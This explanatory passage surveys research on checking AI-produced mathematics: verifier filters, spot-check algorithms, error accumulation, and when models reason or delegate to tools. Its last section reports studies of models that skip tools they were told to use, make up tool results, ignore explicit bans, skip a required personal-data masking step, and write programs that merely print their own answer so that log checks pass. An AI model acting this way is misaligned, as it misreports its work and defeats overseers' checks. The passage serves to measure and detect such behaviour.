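A judge model can then filter the rest. Nie and colleagues measured how many wrong research-level proofs a filter could remove while losing at most 5% of the right ones. Sixteen votes by GPT-OSS-120B removed 35.9% of the wrong proofs, and their own system, OSVerify, removed 58.0%. If a fifth of the proofs are right, an expert would read an average of five for every right one without a filter, about 3.7 with the GPT-OSS-120B votes, and about 2.8 with OSVerify.

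OSVerify looks for errors in the whole proof, then in halves and quarters of it. It checks each alleged error separately, 16 times, and rejects the proof if any one error seems serious enough. The researchers chose the rejection thresholds using the same proofs on which they measured performance, so the figures are probably somewhat optimistic. With stronger models, OSVerify also found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints it reviewed. Experts confirmed the mistakes, though the papers' main conclusions held after revision.

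Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, present an algorithm that decides, one response at a time, when to pay for an expensive check. It works like this:

1. A cheap ("weak") verifier gives the response a score between 0 and 1.
2. If the score is above an upper threshold, the algorithm accepts the response. If it is below a lower threshold, the algorithm rejects it. In between, an expensive ("strong") verifier decides.
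3. Even outside the middle range, the algorithm sends a small random share of responses to the strong verifier.
4. After each strong check, it adjusts the thresholds.

Without the random spot checks, nobody would notice if the weak verifier started giving high scores to wrong responses. Google DeepMind's trial on the Erdős problems had a similar gap because experts never graded the responses the system rejected.

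The user sets a target $\alpha$ for the share of wrong responses that the algorithm may accept without a strong check. Whenever a strong check finds a wrong response, the upper threshold rises by $\eta(1-\alpha)/q$ if the response scored above it, and otherwise falls by $\eta\alpha/q$. Here $\eta$ sets the step size and $q$ is the probability that the response had of getting a strong check. Dividing by $q$ makes a response with a one-in-ten chance of a check count ten times, to stand in for similar responses that went unchecked. With $\alpha = 5\%$ and equal $q$, a step up is 19 times as large as a step down, so the threshold settles where about one wrong response in 20 scores above it. The lower threshold moves similarly to limit the share $\beta$ of right responses that the algorithm rejects without a strong check.

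Kiyani and colleagues prove that after $N$ wrong responses, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of them accepted without a strong check is at most $\alpha + \Delta$, where

$$\Delta = \frac{1 + 2\eta/q_{\min}}{\eta N} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{N q_{\min}}} + \frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{3 N q_{\min}}$$

and $q_{\min}$ is the smallest spot-check probability. The same bound holds for wrongly rejected responses, with $\beta$ in place of $\alpha$ and $N$ counting right responses. The theorem assumes nothing about the problems, the model that solves them or the quality of the weak scores. It does need the spot checks to be truly random, and it treats the strong verifier's verdict as the truth.

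For mathematicians, the main difficulty is the size of $\Delta$. With $\eta = 0.05$, spot checks on 10% of responses and $\delta = 5\%$, $\Delta$ is about 35 percentage points after 1,000 wrong responses and 3 points after 100,000. The guarantee is therefore of little use to someone with a few hundred proofs. It also covers only the average over all responses, so the algorithm could stay within its target while accepting most wrong proofs in one field. In the experiments, the rates were much closer to the target than the theorem guarantees. With a target of 5%, the share of wrong responses accepted ended between 4.7% and 5.4%.

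The tests on mathematics used competition problems. GPT-4o mini wrote solutions until the algorithm accepted one or a limit was reached, and DeepSeek-Chat gave the weak scores. On the hardest problems, using the strong check on every solution gave 63.5% accuracy and took 2.8 strong checks per problem, while the algorithm reached 60% with two. The savings were larger on easier problems, where the weak scores separated right from wrong more clearly, which is discouraging for research, where problems are harder still. The experiment shows how to use fewer strong checks, but its strong check was GPT-4o comparing the answer with the known solution, so it doesn't show how to get such a check when the solution is unknown.

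### What to report

A report on an unverified result should state which tests the result passed, for example that a formula matched a reference value to 20 digits. If the evidence is that several models agreed, the report should name the models and state how many attempts each made and whether any was given the others' answers. It should also include the number of discarded attempts, because one accepted proof out of a hundred attempts is much weaker evidence than one accepted on the only attempt.

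The report should also list the tests that nobody could run, and why. The paper on Kac's walk does this well, stating that nobody has completed an independent line-by-line rederivation. Tests that timed out or needed an expert who wasn't available should be listed too, since readers may otherwise assume they were passed.

Finally, the author should say what would refute the result. For the second ellipse formula, this could have been a note that the formula is exact for circles and segments, that nobody has derived it, and that one accurate perimeter for an ellipse in between would show it was wrong if the values disagreed. A reader could then have refuted the formula in a minute by numerical integration. For a long proof, the author can identify the lemma that seems least certain and describe what a counterexample to it would look like. Nie and colleagues cite the mathematician Henry Cohn's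 warning that publishing unverified AI solutions can irresponsibly shift a lot of work onto other researchers. Identifying the least certain lemma at least shows those researchers where to start checking.

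## When a model should reason and when it should call a tool

Many wrong results come from a slip in a long calculation that a program would have done exactly. A model can do such a calculation by unaided reasoning, where it works out the result in its own text, or by delegation, where it hands the calculation to an external tool, such as Python or SageMath, and uses the output. Unaided reasoning works on anything a model can put into words, but every step may contain a mistake. A tool computes exactly, but the model can still make mistakes when it translates the problem into code or reads the output.

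### How errors add up over many steps

Suppose a model gets each step of a calculation wrong with probability $e$, and one wrong step spoils the answer. All $n$ steps are then right with probability $(1-e)^n$. For an error rate of 0.5%, this gives

$$0.995^{20} \approx 90.5\%, \qquad 0.995^{200} \approx 36.7\%.$$

A model that seems dependable on 20-step calculations would therefore fail on almost two thirds of 200-step ones. To get 200 steps right 95% of the time, it could make only about one mistake in 3,900 steps.

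The formula holds even if errors aren't independent, provided that $e$ is the error rate after a run of correct steps. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that in long runs by AI agents, a wrong step makes the next one roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. An estimate of $e$ that counts every wrong step includes errors that follow from earlier ones, which makes the forecast too pessimistic. The forecast is also too pessimistic if the model notices and corrects some of its mistakes.

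*CodeWalk* (2026) tests a similar formula on program repair, where a model has to fix several bugs in one task. Given the small model Qwen3.5-9B's success rate on single bugs, the formula predicts that it will fix two bugs 19% of the time and three bugs 8% of the time. The observed rates were 17.5% and 6.5%. The formula does not explain the decline of the two strong models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. They can fix the bugs individually, but have trouble when several bugs contribute to the same test failures and they aren't told how many there are.

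The error rate can also rise as a calculation gets longer. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, studied puzzles in which a model has to rearrange a row of up to 16 items by swapping neighbours. For example, it can turn 3 1 2 into 1 3 2 and then into 1 2 3. For GPT-4o, they fitted an error rate of $0.02 + 0.001d$ at step $d$, so the chance of $n$ correct steps is at most about

$$\exp\!\left(-0.02n - 0.0005\,n(n+1)\right).$$

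The formula gives an accuracy of 77% for 10 steps, 50% for 22 and 34% for 30, whereas a constant error rate of 2% per step would give 55% for 30. GPT-4o's measured accuracy was 78% at 10 steps and 34% at 30. The match is close partly because the researchers fitted the formula to these results, but a statistical test also favoured a rising error rate over a constant one.

Models can get even very short calculations wrong. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, measures a model's "zero-error horizon", the largest problem size up to which it makes no mistakes. When told to give only the answer, GPT-5.2 correctly multiplied every pair of numbers up to 126, but it gave 10,314 for $127 \times 82$ (the correct answer is 10,414). It also got the parity of the string 11000 wrong (whether it has an odd or even number of ones).

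A model's horizon changes with the wording of the question, so it is a warning sign rather than a guarantee. For Qwen2.5-14B, five wordings of the multiplication task gave horizons from 26 to 43. Models with the same average accuracy can also have different horizons. The 32B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5 were both 98.6% accurate on products up to $99 \times 99$, but their first errors came at 34 and 43. A model with access to a calculator can still make these mistakes if it does a small multiplication itself.

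### What exact computation adds

Guo and colleagues also let the models call an exact solver, which takes less than a tenth of a second per puzzle. On puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps, the 12 models solved 17–42% unaided and 76–94% with the solver. Encouraging them to reason longer added only about one percentage point, and telling them the exact number of swaps added four to seven. The solver made no mistakes. The remaining failures, 6–24% of the puzzles, occurred when models formatted a request badly or copied the solution incorrectly.

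These figures are an upper limit on what delegation could add, because the solver did the entire task and was always right. The study also used older models, such as GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models can probably manage more than the 19 to 31 steps at which unaided accuracy fell to 50%.

When a model delegates a calculation, it writes code instead of prose, and a computer runs the code. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, measured the effects of these two changes separately on 40 kinds of task, including arithmetic, sorting and graph algorithms. Six models, most of them small ones from 2024 and 2025, were right 17.2% of the time when they reasoned in prose, 17.4% when they wrote a program and worked out its output themselves, and 48.8% when Python ran the same programs. Almost all of the improvement therefore came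 from having a computer run the code. Since Python executes a program exactly, most of the remaining errors must come from programs that were wrong or didn't finish.

Some problems require a search through a huge number of combinations, which suits a tool even better. Pati, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MathConstraint*, asked models to find an object that meets a list of conditions or to report that none exists. One type of problem asks for a ruler on which no two pairs of marks are the same distance apart. Marks at 0, 1, 4 and 6 work, because the six distances are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. With tools, the models could run Python and SAT solvers, which are programs that decide whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. The table gives the percentage of problems solved:

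| Model | Hard set, unaided | Hard set, with tools | Easy set, unaided | Easy set, with tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.9 | 80.9 | 87.6 | 91.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.6 | 77.5 | 85.3 | 90.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5 | 70.5 | 75.2 | 89.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 58.1 | 66.6 | 85.0 | 87.2 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 39.5 | 41.3 | 82.7 | 71.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 39.5 | 36.5 | 69.2 | 71.4 |

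Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained the most because it scored only 18.5% without tools, below the 30.7% it would have got by always answering that the requested object didn't exist. It correctly judged whether an object existed 72% of the time but rarely constructed one. Pati and colleagues ran it without extended thinking, so the solver may have replaced reasoning the model could have done under other settings.

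DeepSeek V4-Pro hardly gained on the hard set and lost 11 points on the easy one, so access to a solver doesn't help a model that cannot formulate the problem for it. Even models that could do this usually needed several attempts to write, run and debug the code. The limit was eight rounds of tool calls, and when the researchers replayed the runs with a limit of four, some models lost up to 37 points. The models were not told about either limit, and might have made better use of four rounds if they had been.

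On research mathematics, the gains were smaller. When Snopov and Magai gave models access to SageMath, GPT-5.5 went from solving 90 of their 133 problems (67.7%) to solving 100 (75.2%). Claude Opus 4.8 also gained ten problems. Qwen 3.7-Max's solve rate rose from 42.1% to 69.9%, while Kimi K2.7's rose by only 1.5 points. A gain of ten problems could be partly luck, but all 15 models improved, by 9.7 points on average. The models with tools could also look up documentation and work over several rounds, so SageMath may not account for all of the improvement.

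The cost of using tools varied far more across models than the benefit. Models used between 4.5 and 99 times as many tokens, the units of text for which providers charge, as they did without tools. The largest increase was for Qwen 3.7-Max, whose answers without tools were very short. With tools, GPT-5.5 used about 34,000 tokens per problem, the fewest of any model. MiniMax M3 used 16 times as many, and its solve rate was 19.6 percentage points lower.

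The best models typically finished in three or four rounds and used SageMath mainly to check an answer they had already derived. Weaker models more often searched for the answer by computation until they reached the limit of 15 calls, as DeepSeek V3.2 did on 90 of the 133 problems. A long series of calls was usually a sign that the model was stuck. After a failed call, the next call succeeded only 16% of the time for Claude Sonnet 5, which often retried computations that were too large to finish, and 69–77% of the time for the models that recovered best.

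The gain from tools also varied by field of mathematics. In combinatorics, where a computer can list many small cases, the average solve rate rose from 41% to 60% with tools. In partial differential equations, it rose by only 2.2 percentage points. Four problems were solved only by models working without tools.

*SCOPE* (Zhou and Li, 2026) divides the work more strictly. A very small language model chooses each step of a proof from a fixed list of operations, a symbolic program does the arithmetic, and a template turns the result into Lean code. The system proved 191 of 218 problems, while a language model about 50 times larger, which had to write the Lean proofs itself, proved 18. This comparison is uneven because Zhou and Li designed their system for three narrow families of problems and tested it on those families. Comparing two versions of the system is more informative. In an earlier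 version, the small model chose each step using numbers that were one step out of date, and it proved only 117 problems. The arithmetic was equally exact in both versions, so the improvement came from giving the model the current result before it chose the next step.

### When tools make results worse

In *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026), a system split each of 20 mathematics problems into parts, solved them, checked them with SymPy and combined the results. It got 16, 15 and 13 problems right in three runs, while the same language model without the system got all 20 right every time. The SymPy checker had passed all 42 of its own tests, but the language model sometimes gave it the wrong subproblem or changed a checked answer when combining the parts. Because the model alone scored perfectly, the test could show harm but not improvement. It also used a single model family, and a better-built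 system might have done less damage.

This can happen with newer models too. In First Proof's October round, MerLean did worse than GPT-6 Astra alone, although ProofCouncil, which also used GPT-6 Astra, did better.

The format of tool calls may itself reduce accuracy. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, gave models school word problems, most of them with added sentences that were plausible but unhelpful. They then introduced tool use one part at a time, with these accuracies:

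| Condition | GPT-4.1 mini | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reasoning | 90.7% | 91.4% | 85.4% |
| Tool-calling format, no tool | 86.8% | 78.6% | 84.8% |
| Tool that returns nothing useful | 48.8% | 50.9% | 30.6% |
| Working calculator | 76.6% | 75.8% | 52.1% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop of 28 to 54 points between the second and third rows to the tool-calling procedure. This probably overstates the procedure's effect, because waiting for results from a useless tool can do harm that a working tool would not. But models still scored 14 to 33 points lower with a working calculator than with ordinary reasoning, however that loss is divided among causes. The extra sentences aren't the main cause, since GPT-4.1 mini fell from 93.2% to 75.4% on the original problems, which don't include them.

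The calculator helped little here because the models could already do the arithmetic. Of the problems that a model solved with the working calculator but not with the useless tool, it also solved 90–95% by ordinary reasoning. In at least half of the failures with a calculator, the model had not completed enough successful calculations to reach the answer. The loss was much smaller, 0.6 to 2.5 points, on questions that mainly required finding facts in a text. All three models are small or date from 2025, so the size of the loss may be different for current models.

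Models also call tools when they don't need them. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, sorted school problems for each model by whether it solved them in at least half of eight unaided attempts. They then let the model decide when to use tools:

| Model | Easy problems, unaided | Easy, with tools | Hard problems, unaided | Hard, with tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
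| GPT-5.2 | 99.3% | 95.0% | 11.2% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.0% | 86.5% | 11.9% | 62.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.0% | 72.8% | 23.4% | 68.5% |

The study appears to use the same unaided attempts to sort the problems by difficulty and to score them. If so, some of the losses on easy problems and gains on hard ones would appear even without tools, because problems that a model solved by luck count as easy and ones it missed by bad luck count as hard. This effect is very unlikely to explain Gemini's gain of 51 points.

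The number of calls is better evidence of poor decisions about when to call a tool. Gemini 3 Pro made 0.86 calls per easy problem and 0.88 per hard one, and Claude Haiku 4.5 called tools less often on the problems that were hard for it. Zeng and colleagues attribute part of the problem to training that rewards only a correct final answer and does not penalize needless calls. When they also rewarded efficiency, a 7-billion-parameter model made 66.7% fewer calls without losing accuracy.

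### An answer or a proof

Suppose someone asks for the smallest value of $x + 4/x$ for positive $x$. A program can try a million values and report 4, at $x = 2$. This is the right answer, but the search does not prove that no other value of $x$ gives less. The identity

$$x + \frac{4}{x} - 4 = \frac{(x-2)^2}{x}$$

does, because the right-hand side is never negative. A model with code access can easily stop after the search.

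Access to a tool can improve a model's answers while making its written reasoning less complete, an effect that Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) call "tool-induced myopia" in *From Proof to Program*. They tested seven models on 1,000 competition problems chosen because code would help but not be enough for a full solution. Access to Python raised o4-mini's answer accuracy from 45.1% to 64.4%, the largest gain, and GPT-5's from 67.5% to 71.9%. Among solutions with correct answers, those written with Python left out an average of 48.8% of the reference solution's steps, compared with 46.2% for those written without it. For GPT-5, the share rose from 38.8% to 43.8%.

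The average effect is small, and a missing step may only mean that the model found another valid method. A judge model comparing the solutions directly preferred the ones written without Python 52.4% of the time, but for Claude Opus 4 it preferred the ones written with Python, by 58.6% to 41.3%. The reasoning generally got worse as the number of calls rose, but harder problems could explain both. So the study gives fairly good evidence that a correct answer obtained with code may rest on a weak argument, but not that code access always harms reasoning. The models date from 2025, and a judge model's preference is an unreliable check.

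One of Snopov and Magai's examples shows the same gap in research mathematics. GPT-5.5 had to find a formula for the torsion order of knots in a family with two parameters, $p$ and $k$. With $k = 1$, its SageMath calculations for $p = 2, 3, 4, 5, 6$ suggested the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so it conjectured that the torsion order is $p - 1$. It then tested whether the pattern held for other values of $k$. Mathematicians often find formulas this way, and the task required nothing more because the benchmark graded only the final expression. Using the formula in a theorem would still require a proof for every $p$ and $k$.

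### Choosing for a given problem

Let $t$ be the probability that a model states a problem correctly to the tool and then uses the result correctly. If the tool itself makes no mistakes, delegation is more reliable whenever $t > (1-e)^n$. The table shows the number of steps from which this is true:

| Chance that the model uses the tool correctly | 2% error per step | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
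| 99% | 1 | 3 | 21 |
| 95% | 3 | 11 | 103 |
| 80% | 12 | 45 | 447 |

A calculation of several hundred exact steps should almost always go to a tool. For five or ten steps, the choice depends on the model and on how easy the problem is to state for the tool. Multiplying two numbers takes one line of code, which leaves little room for translation errors, so a tool makes sense even for a short product if the result matters. A question about all smooth surfaces with a certain property may have no useful translation, in which case the model has to reason about it.

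Better models make fewer errors of both kinds. A lower $e$ favours unaided reasoning and a higher $t$ favours the tool, so progress does not clearly favour either. The newest models in the comparisons with and without tools, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, are older than GPT-6 Astra, and step counts measured on GPT-4o should not be used as limits for current systems. It is better to measure both rates on the model and type of problem in question. A user can estimate $t$, for instance, by having the model write code for small cases with known answers and counting how often the final answer is right.

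The consequences of an unnoticed error also matter. Yin recommends accepting a weaker check when an error would do little harm, but requiring a complete one when it would do serious harm and the property can be expressed in a form that a tool can decide. A short calculation in a published proof justifies a tool call, even though the same calculation in a rough estimate may not.

A model can combine reasoning and tool use on the same problem. It can plan the solution in prose and delegate each long calculation, or use a tool only to repair faulty steps. *Reason Popper-ly* (2026) tests such repairs on multi-step reasoning problems, using a symbolic logic program to find and correct errors in individual steps. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 59.9% to 75.1%, and Claude Sonnet's from 56.9% to 71.4%.

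If the reader needs only a number, it may be enough to give the code, its output and a reason to believe that the code answers the right question. If the reader needs a proof, the model should use the tool for calculations inside the argument and to produce certificates wherever possible. The model then has to write out why the computed cases cover the general claim, or prove in Lean that they do.

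The system's developers should decide in advance when the model reasons and when it calls a tool, because the number of calls models make has little to do with how hard the problem is. Instructing a model to use a tool does not guarantee that it will, since models sometimes answer without making the call.

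## How often models skip tools they were told to use

The bypass rate is the share of tasks in which a model told to use a tool answers without a recorded call to it. This rate matters because a user who asks for a SageMath computation and gets back a number can't tell from the number alone whether SageMath or the model computed it.

A brief literature search found no study that measures how often frontier models skip a computer algebra system they were told to use on mathematics, though one may exist. The nearest evidence comes from mathematics tests where the model chooses whether to use a tool, and from tests in other subjects where it is told to use one. The rates in these tests range from 0% to 100%. Much of that spread comes from researchers giving the models different instructions and counting different things.

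### What to count

A missing call means different things under different instructions:

| Condition | Example | What a missing call means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Available | The prompt lists SageMath and leaves the choice to the model | The model chose to work alone |
| Recommended | "Prefer SageMath for long calculations" | The model passed over advice |
| Instructed | "Compute this determinant with SageMath" | The model bypassed the tool |
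| Enforced | The surrounding software rejects any answer that comes without a call | The enforcement failed |

Strictly, a bypass rate can be measured only when models are told to use a tool. Many studies make a tool available without telling the model to use it, so a model that makes no call hasn't disobeyed an instruction.

A model told to compute a determinant in SageMath can bypass it in several ways. It can answer without calling any tool, or it can use a different one, such as Python with rounded decimals, and lose the exactness the user wanted. It can also write "SageMath gives −2" without having run SageMath. If the model runs SageMath but then gives a different answer, the log still contains the call and the case doesn't count as a bypass, so ignored outputs should be counted separately.

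The denominator of the skip rate should contain every task in which the model was told to use a tool, had a working one, and gave an answer. Tasks that don't need the tool dilute the rate. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) gave models 750 tasks that needed a tool and 250 that did not. Grok 4.3 skipped the tool on 11.8% of the 750, but those skips would be only about 9% of all 1,000 tasks. Runs that end without an answer belong in a separate count, as do runs in which the tool crashed and the model finished the calculation itself.

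The measured rate of skipping also depends on the unit counted. *TOOLMATH* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) counts a problem as tool use if the model made at least one valid call. By that measure, a model that should check five lemmas in Lean but checks only one does not count as having skipped Lean.

### Why the count has to come from logs

A model's text is poor evidence of what it ran. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes a chat in which a user asked for the number of parameters in a neural network. The model answered 7,155,072 and supplied a script to count them. The user ran the script and got 6,565,536. In another chat, a model wrote code to compute correlation coefficients and then listed the values the output "would be".

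*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) reports how often models make up results instead of getting them from the tools available. The tasks involved simulated calendars, weather services and medical records, so a model could not know the answer without calling a tool. A simple rule flagged every run in which no tool had returned anything but the model still reported a result, such as a temperature or a successful booking. The share of flagged runs ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5% for Hermes 3, a small open model. Gemini 2.0 Flash was at 38.5%. These figures are lower bounds, because the rule missed about a third of the cases that a judge model identified.

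The cause was largely the harness, the software that passes messages between a model and its tools. Commercial models had 469 runs without a tool call. In 462 of them, the model wrote a tool request and a final answer in the same response, and the harness accepted the answer and ended the run before the tool could start. Qwen2.5-14B's share of runs with a tool call rose from 61% to 93.5% with a different interface, built into the model's own software. These rates therefore describe a model together with its harness rather than the model alone.

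Graders that see only the answer can miss that a model skipped its tools. A grader that looked for matching words scored Gemini 2.0 Flash at 63.4%, while Gurram's program, which compared the log with what the tools should have returned, scored it at 5.6%. The model had run no tool in 94% of these tasks. People also missed skipped tools. In eight of the 18 runs where a majority of three annotators disagreed with Gurram's program, the annotators had accepted a plausible result although no tool had run. Their reference answers only described the task, which made this mistake easy to make.

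In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) showed nine people the text of sessions in which a model had either followed a prescribed procedure or taken a shortcut. A majority of them recognised none of the 15 sessions in which the model had followed the procedure. Six judge models were right 40–53% of the time on average, compared with 33% for guessing among the three possible answers. A program that read the logs agreed with reference labels at least 95% of the time, but on an easier version of the question with only two possible answers.

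Shin uses information theory to argue that no reader, human or machine, can recover a model's actions from its text. The mathematics supports this only for actions that leave no trace in the text. Since the judge models did somewhat better than guessing, the text seems to contain some information about the actions, but not enough to rely on.

A model's final result is no better evidence of tool use than its text. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the state of a system after a run cannot reveal whether an agent followed the right procedure. It checks the sequence of calls instead, against rules for which calls must appear, which must not, and in what order. In mathematics, such a rule could require a successful Lean check after the last change to a proof.

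*OSWorld-Science* (2026) tests how well 12 models operate scientific programs, and includes 20 tasks that involve the statistics packages SAS and R. It grades only the files and the state of the applications at the end of a run, so a correct number in a file could have come from SAS or from a short script. The average scores on these tasks, roughly 66% to 97%, therefore don't measure how often models used SAS. Anyone who wants that rate would have to compute it from the benchmark's logs of the code executed at every step.

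### When the choice is left to the model

Choi and colleagues come closest to measuring this in mathematics. They turned the steps of worked solutions to competition problems into Python functions, then gave the model a description of each function but not its code. The prompt explained how to make a call "if you need a tool", so tool use was optional. Given exactly the right functions for each problem, GPT-5 called one on 3.9% of the problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 5.4% and Claude 4.6 on 65.6%. All three got 98–99% of the answers right.

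Working without tools did these models no visible harm. A high call rate wasn't a sign of skill either, since the small model Qwen2.5-7B called a tool on 89.1% of the problems and got 59.6% right. When the researchers replaced the right functions with ones written for other problems, Claude's call rate fell to 15.2%, evidently because it took the descriptions into account, and its accuracy hardly changed. The problems were too easy for a strong model to need the functions. On a harder set of 329 problems, having the right functions helped much more.

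Questions that models often get wrong are a better test of their judgment. In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) gave nine open-weight models two sets of questions that require combining several facts. In one condition, the prompt offered a free helper called `ask_expert` that would return a correct worked answer. The models still answered directly on 18.9% to 96.2% of the questions, depending on the model and the question set. Between 11.1% and 45.1% of those direct answers were to questions that the same model had got wrong without a tool.

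How often models answered directly depended more on the question set than on the model. In one set, the prompt includes the passages needed for the answer, and models answered 64–96% of the questions directly. In the other, which consists of yes/no questions such as whether Gandhi watched the television series Bonanza, eight of the nine models answered 19–44% directly.

On the first set, Qwen3-32B answered 87.9% of the questions directly, and 29.4% of those were questions it had failed without help, or about 26% of all questions. Since the model failed about 34% of all questions without help, it did not use a guaranteed correct answer on roughly three quarters of the questions where it needed one.

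This is still not a bypass rate, because the prompt left the decision to the model. The calls were also never executed, so the study measures the decision to ask for help and not its effect on accuracy. And a model can sometimes answer a question it failed before. In runs with an ordinary search or retrieval tool, where the model again chose to answer by itself, it correctly answered 13.9% of the questions it had previously failed.

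### When the instructions require the tool

Soni's benchmark has a stricter condition. A shared prompt for each subject tells the model when to call a tool and when to answer directly, and the 750 tasks that need a tool come from finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. The tools return invented values that differ from what a model is likely to remember, so an answer from memory will usually be wrong. A "Tool-Skip" is a task of this kind without a valid executed call. Nineteen models had these skip rates:

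| Model | Skipped | Model | Skipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.8% | Gemma 4 31B | 19.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.1% | Qwen3.6-27B | 19.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 14.2% | Llama 3.1 8B | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 14.2% | Qwen3.5-27B | 21.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.6% | Gemma 4 27B | 24.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 16.0% | Llama 3.1 70B | 24.2% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 17.5% | GLM-4.7-Flash | 24.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 18.6% | Qwen3.5-9B | 26.5% |
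| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.9% | Qwen2.5-7B | 28.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 19.0% | | |

Half of the models skipped the tool on at least 19% of the tasks that required it. Larger models did not always skip it less often, as Qwen2.5-72B skipped it more than the 32B version did. With 750 tasks per model, differences of two or three percentage points may be due to chance.

Some of these skips may have been unintended. Llama 3.1 8B called a tool on 98% of the control questions, which needed none, yet its skip rate was 20.6% on the tasks that needed one. Malformed calls could be one reason, since only valid, executed calls count. Soni also limited each response to 1,024 tokens, so a model that reasons at length may have run out of room before making a call. However, the table leaves out two models that wrote tool-style answers without a proper call, so the true range is wider. None of the 19 models is among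 the strongest of late 2026.

Shin's experiments concern a call to another tool. A model has to check 50 files, and can either open each file separately or read them all with one batch command. Shin counted the model as compliant when it opened the files one at a time, and varied the wording of the request, with ten sessions for each model and wording:

| Model | "Do NOT batch read" | "Deadline tomorrow" | "As a senior auditor" | "Check these files" |
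| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 70% | 60% | 0% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 90% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 48% | 62% | 0% |

The paper's main result is the column of zeros. But "check these files" doesn't tell the model to open them individually, and if the prompt said nothing more, using a batch command was reasonable. The paper also reports that Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten of these sessions, which suggests that the prompt described one. A deadline alone is no reason to open files one by one either, so the prompts probably contained more than these short phrases.

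The results for "Do NOT batch read" are the safest to use because that instruction is explicit. The bypass rates are 0% for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o mini, 7% for Gemini, 10% for Mistral, 90% for Llama and 100% for GPT-4o. All six models are now old, and ten sessions per cell is a small sample, but chance is unlikely to explain a difference between 0% and 100%.

Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, studied puzzles and scheduling problems, which are closer to mathematics. They told three reasoning models to write a program that solves each problem, and not to solve it themselves while reasoning. In a toy version, Ann, Bob and Cy must sit in three chairs so that Ann is left of Bob and Cy is not in chair 1. The model should write these conditions down for a solver, or write a program that searches for a seating, without working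 out the answer first.

In 85% of 2,000 attempts, the reasoning contained some of this forbidden work, which took up 24% of all reasoning tokens. The models often disobeyed, but they mostly did not bypass the program, which usually computed the answer again from scratch. Of the 1,791 programs that ran, 163 (9%) reused something from the model's own answer. In 88 of these, the model had written some of its decisions into the program, and in 28 it had set up the search to find its own answer. The other 47, or 2.6% of the programs that ran, printed an answer without computing it, like a seating program that consists of the line "Ann 1, Bob 2, Cy 3". Forty of those came from GPT-OSS-120B on one scheduling dataset.

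These 47 programs would pass a log check that only confirms a program ran. When the model's own answer was right, all 26 programs that printed it passed the test of their output. When the model's own answer was wrong, none of the 19 programs that printed it was correct, whereas 32% of the 84 programs that searched independently were. The log therefore has to include the code, and a person or a tool has to check that the code computes the answer.

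### Why models skip tools

Some explanations for skipped calls have experimental support, because changing a single factor changed the call rate. One such factor is the harness. Qwen2.5-14B's call rate rose from 61% to 93.5% when the harness changed. The harness is also the easiest factor to rule out before attributing skipped calls to the model.

Unclear instructions are another reason models skip tools. In Shin's experiments, the wording of the request explained 36% of the variation in compliance, and its position in the conversation explained only 9%. After a single corrective message, the model complied fully in all 30 sessions. But clear wording is not always enough. GPT-4o ignored the explicit ban on batch reading every time, and when Amonkar and colleagues added warnings to their prompts, the forbidden reasoning fell by only a quarter. It fell by 97%, with no loss of accuracy, when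 they replaced the problem's values with placeholders that only the program could fill in. The models Soni tested all received the same prompts and still differed by a factor of more than two, so wording alone can't explain the differences between them.

Models are also more likely to skip a required procedure when an easier one is available. When Shin removed the batch command, average compliance rose from 0% to 74.7%, although Llama reached only 24%. Making a batch tool give deceptive results had no detectable effect on how often models used it. Convenience does not fully explain the skipping, because models also skipped a required procedure in a task with no batch command. They had to find and mask personal data before analysing a text, and they skipped this step in 96% of sessions.

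Saxena and Upadhyay compared how often models called a free and perfect helper with how often they called an ordinary search tool, which may fail and needs a well-chosen query. The helper got more requests in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and question set, and the median change was a fall of 1.5 percentage points. If the cost of a call were the main obstacle, models should have called the helper more often. They may not have believed its description, but the result is evidence against cost as the main explanation on these questions.

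Misplaced confidence is a better-supported explanation for why models skip tools. The same researchers stopped a model just before the end of its reasoning and added either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer" to otherwise identical text. Adding the sentence of doubt raised the share of tool calls by a median of 20.6 percentage points compared with adding the sentence of confidence, and by 53 to 70 points in two larger models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and MiniMax M3.

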